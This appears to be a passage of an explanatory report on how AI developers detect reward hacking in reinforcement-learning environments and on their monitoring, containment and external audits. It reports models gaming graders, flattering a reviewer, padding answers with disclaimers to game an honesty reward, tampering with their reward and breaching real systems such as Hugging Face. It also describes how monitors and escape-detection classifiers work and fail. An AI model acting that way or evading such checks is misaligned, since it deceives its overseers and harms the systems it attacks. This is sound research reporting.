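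Xiaomi screened its MiMo-V2.6 environments with a dedicated hack agent until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit. General Reasoning used the environments that Xiaomi released and found that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, about a fifth, still had the finished implementation on another branch of the project's repository. If Xiaomi screened these tasks in the form it released, its agent missed a fairly simple leak. But the leak may have arisen when Xiaomi prepared the tasks for release, or Xiaomi's own training setup may have kept agents away from those files.

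A policy used as an auditor may already have learned from an exploit by the time developers recognise it in the transcripts. Audits during a run limit damage that an audit beforehand could have prevented.

### How Anthropic reviews environments

Anthropic's experience shows that developers have to act on flaws in time as well as find them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has been building tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, to monitor what models learn in reinforcement learning. It had not noticed that model's tendency to reward hack until late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers (models that sort transcripts into categories) to an automated review of every environment before and during training. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of this review language models perform.

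While monitoring a training run in February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview and rolled the model back by three days. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats.

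An auditor checking environments for faulty tests would have found it hard to predict either habit. The notes carried over from one set of tasks to another, so the auditor would have had to consider the mixture of environments as well as each one separately. The disclaimers exploited a reward meant to improve the model's behavior. To foresee them, the auditor would have had to ask which dishonest or unhelpful answers might look honest to the grader. After the rollback, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint without these habits and changed the environments.

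The finished Mythos Preview model still hacked when tasks were impossible. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the model's system card, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. These tests took place outside the training environments, so they measure the model's remaining tendency to hack and don't measure how many loopholes those environments still had.

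By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than staff could vet them, filter out hacks, or fix configuration errors. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment. The company had also found that, in a fraction of its runs, it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs them. Environment owners tested and repaired their work during that time, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another run.

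During this freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. This figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as environments that allowed reward hacking. It can't be compared directly with General Reasoning's repairs to 114 repositories, because General Reasoning counted fixes of every kind over a whole run, while Anthropic was examining environments that had already been through earlier reviews.

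Some flawed environments stayed in training after the automated monitors had flagged them, because human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise. Fewer false alarms would also give reviewers less reason to distrust the next flag. Requiring that each suspected exploit be run, as in Rajan's audit, could help by giving reviewers evidence they can check. This would help less with exploits such as the disclaimers, where someone still has to judge whether an answer deserves its reward.

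Later in the year, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape from them. The company modified the classifier so that training wouldn't encourage models to evade it, but hasn't published how. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

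### What happens when the loopholes stay in

Anthropic also tested the effects of leaving known loopholes open. It trained a model on 80 real environments, all of which had either been reward-hacked in at least one earlier run or been found hackable in a quality review. The trained model was strongly motivated to achieve high scores. In simulations, it attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

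Qi, Wright and colleagues report that the starting model never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, so training on hackable environments is a plausible cause of the attacks. But all 80 environments were chosen for their flaws, which gave the model much more opportunity to learn hacking than a normal mixture, where most environments are sound. The result fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' earlier finding that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment.

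Anthropic found some of the loopholes in the 80 environments by monitoring real runs and others by reviewing the environments. It could calculate the recall of its review by counting how many of the loopholes used in real runs the reviewers had already identified. Recall would be a much more informative measure of anticipation than the total number of flagged environments.

Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve. They recommend attacking environments to find flaws, monitoring training transcripts, and using techniques that limit the harm from the hacking that remains. One such technique, inoculation prompting, presents hacking as acceptable during training, as in the earlier Anthropic experiment.

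### What OpenAI requires before a run continues

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained at a smaller scale to observe the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

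Developers can look for exploits in a smaller training run before starting the full one. The advantage is that these exploits come from actual reinforcement learning rather than from a prompt that asks for them. Forecasts by Deng and colleagues suggest that small runs can help predict when a larger model will begin to hack, but the larger model may use different exploits, as happened in *Countdown-Code*.

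In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk supported by evidence, like those required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards this goal and acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI because new abilities emerge as models improve.

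According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines start with making sure hacking isn't rewarded. Developers should have AI agents and people review the training data, and graders should penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Developers should also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, since rewards based on it could teach the model to hide its intentions.

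The review of training data can catch a loophole before the policy uses it. A penalty applies only after the policy has tried an exploit and the grader has detected it. METR warns that a penalty may also teach the policy to hide its exploits. Repairing the environment avoids that risk, but it takes longer and may lead the policy to another loophole.

The guidelines also recommend that developers use checkpoints from frontier training runs to test the security of the systems that contain the models. A checkpoint from the same run should be a better guide to what the policy can do than an older or weaker model, and it has acquired some of the habits that training produces. These tests are meant to find weaknesses in containment, but developers could also use checkpoints to look for loopholes in graders. None of the conditions that The Indian Express describes requires a forecast of which exploits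 a model will learn.

OpenAI also monitors runs as they proceed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activations at every token (a small unit of text) it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

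This system checks mainly for dangerous behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. Even when it works well, it might miss a policy that reward hacks by storing the answers to a test, so developers also need to search for loopholes in graders.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, judged that OpenAI's guidelines would be far ahead of current practice if the company fully implemented them, but doubted whether they would be enough. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

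### Checking developers' own records

Developers' records are good evidence that particular exploits occurred. General Reasoning gives the scores, the number of sessions and the mechanism for several hacks, and other researchers can look for the same flaws in the public environments. The records are weaker evidence of how common hacking is, because a company that finds more loopholes may have worse environments or may have searched more carefully. Developers also choose what to publish and have an interest in showing that their safeguards work.

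Even a developer that wants to find every problem can miss some. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations in July. Anthropic used an agent to search for relevant transcripts, scanned about 141,000 of them, and identified three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. These were evaluations rather than training runs, but an audit of training rollouts can fail in the same way if the developer overlooks some of them before the analysis begins.

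Outside assessors may be able to check some of these records. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. One of its tasks is to assess whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers' intentions. The team will receive selected checkpoints, relevant training data, flagged behaviours and records of how OpenAI intervened in training.

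OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger argues that these terms fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

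The records of interventions could be particularly useful for studying anticipation. If they include dates, assessors could compare the loopholes reviewers flagged before training with those models later used, and estimate how many exploits the review caught in advance, at least in the environments OpenAI lets them examine.
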